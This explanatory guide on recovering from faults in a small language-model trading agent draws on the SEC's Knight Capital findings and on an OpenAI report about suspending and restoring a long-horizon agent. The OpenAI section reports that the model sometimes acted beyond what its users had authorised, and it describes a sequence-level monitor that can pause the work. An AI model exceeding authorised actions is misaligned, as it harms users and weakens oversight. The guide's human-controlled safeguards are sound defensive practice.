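Knight Capital was a US broker whose trading made up about 10 per cent of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, faulty software sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives this sequence:

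1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005, the firm moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order had filled, and didn't retest the function.
2. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code in stages for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on 1 August. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
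3. From about 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
4. Customers' orders for the programme carried a marker that had once activated Power Peg. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter was gone.
5. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. Power Peg was still on those machines, so the marker now activated it there too.

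The 212 customer orders that triggered the fault led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and another $3.15 billion in short positions. Combined, these positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute.

The account that collected many of the unwanted trades had a $2 million position limit, but no code blocked orders once the account exceeded it. The main monitoring screen didn't display the limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

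Installing the code in stages probably gave Knight little protection, because the orders it was meant to handle didn't start until 1 August. The quiet days in Hale's trial have the same weakness.

The e-mails contained the right clue, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. Hale may likewise miss a message about a missing stop order if her runner sends forty routine ones a day. Routine results should go into the evening summary, and only faults should make her phone ring.

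Knight's attempted repair shows why Hale should stop new orders before she changes anything, and why restoring an old version can be dangerous if something else has changed. Knight restored its old code while the new orders kept arriving. Hale could make a similar mistake by restoring last month's instructions but leaving this month's notes in the agent's memory, a combination she had never tested. She needs to restore the instructions, notes, code and settings together, then run a dry run.

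Some parts of the Knight case don't apply to a small language-model agent like Hale's. Knight's staff had minutes to respond, while Hale's agent can make at most four purchases a day and her limits cap the cost. Knight's fault was also repeatable, because the same marker activated the same code each time. A language model can make a mistake once and then answer the same input correctly, so one successful rerun doesn't prove that Hale has fixed the problem.

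### How OpenAI restored a suspended agent

A more recent case involves a language-model agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company suspended internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods. The model sometimes went beyond what its users had authorised, in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI noticed because it had limited who could use the model and was monitoring that use.

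Before switching the model back on, the company turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable one by one can add up to something the user wouldn't approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

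OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access under continued monitoring. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This is a company's account of its own model, without failure rates, and several weeks is a short time. OpenAI also notes that a replay doesn't always produce the same misbehaviour, so the agent may pass partly by luck. Still, the order of the steps is sensible and easy to copy. Hale can save the inputs from every failure, replay each one 20 times after a repair, and restore only some of the agent's permissions at first.

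She can also copy the idea of checking whole sequences. Once a week, her evening review can include a list of all purchases, sorted by company and printed beside her instructions.

### When Hale's agent loses its permission

Hale writes down the triggers in advance, so that she doesn't have to invent rules during a fault:

| Trigger | Immediate response | Stage afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A missed cycle | Hale checks the account and its open orders | Watched orders, unless she knows the cause by the evening |
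| A holding without a stop order | The runner blocks purchases and restores the stop | Approved orders, unless the broker removed the stop for a known reason |
| A mismatch with the broker's record | The runner blocks purchases, and sales need approval | Approved orders, unless she can explain it that evening |
| A duplicate order, or one that contradicts the instructions | The runner blocks purchases, and Hale cancels any still open | Approved orders |
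| A 10 per cent drawdown | All new orders need approval | Approved orders |
| An order sent after a halt or above a hard limit | Hale disconnects the runner and cancels open purchases in the broker's app | Dry run |

Code can remove permissions as soon as it detects a trigger, but only Hale can restore them. The agent must have no access to the reset. If a trigger keeps firing without a real fault, Hale can change it on a Saturday and write down why, but she shouldn't change it while an alarm is active.

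### Conditions for readmission

Suppose the account holds six shares in a retailer, and the agent orders six more at 15:30 on Wednesday 17 March. The order fills for four shares, and the rest expires at the close. The runner records all six as filled, so its evening check finds 10 shares at the broker and 12 in its own record. Hale had tested partial fills, but never one in which the rest of the order expired.

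She explains the mismatch that evening, but the cause is a fault in her own code. The agent therefore returns to approved orders, and gets its permission back only if it meets these conditions:

- **A reproduced cause.** Hale can make the old code fail in the same way in paper trading.
- **A tested repair.** The new code handles that case correctly 20 times and passes all the earlier fault tests.
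- **A search for similar faults.** She tests other orders that end halfway, such as one she cancels after a partial fill. The SEC criticised Knight for responding to earlier incidents only by preventing the exact same problem.
- **An account in order.** Every position matches the broker's record, and every holding has a stop order for the right number of shares.
- **A gradual return.** The agent completes 16 cycles with approval and 20 watched cycles without a fault.
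- **Working alarms.** A deliberately missed cycle makes Hale's phone ring, and a halt stops a live cycle.
- **A new decision.** A friend reads the file, and Hale grants a new permission with a new end date.

If she repairs the code on Saturday 20 March, the agent can trade with approval from Monday 22 to Thursday 25 March. The exchange closes for Good Friday, and the five watched days run from Monday 29 March to Friday 2 April. She can then make her decision on Saturday 3 April at the earliest, the day her original permission was already due for review.

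On their own, 36 clean cycles would be weak evidence, because an agent with a failure rate of about 8 per cent could also produce them. But the repair affects only the runner's bookkeeping, so Hale can still rely on the 235 cycles that tested the agent's decisions. When she fixed a duplicate purchase in December, she had only 11 days of earlier evidence and restarted the whole count.

She should restart the trial again if the agent misreads an instruction during unattended trading. Even if one sentence would correct the problem, the trial missed a mistake in the agent's decisions. The agent goes back to replay, then through the later stages, and needs another 60 clean watched days before it trades unattended.

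If Hale can't find the cause of a fault, she keeps approving the orders until she either finds it or replaces the part of the system that must contain the cause and tests the replacement. Two weeks without the fault would be weak evidence that it was gone, because a fault that occurs in 1 per cent of cycles has a 67 per cent chance of not appearing in the 40 cycles run in that time.
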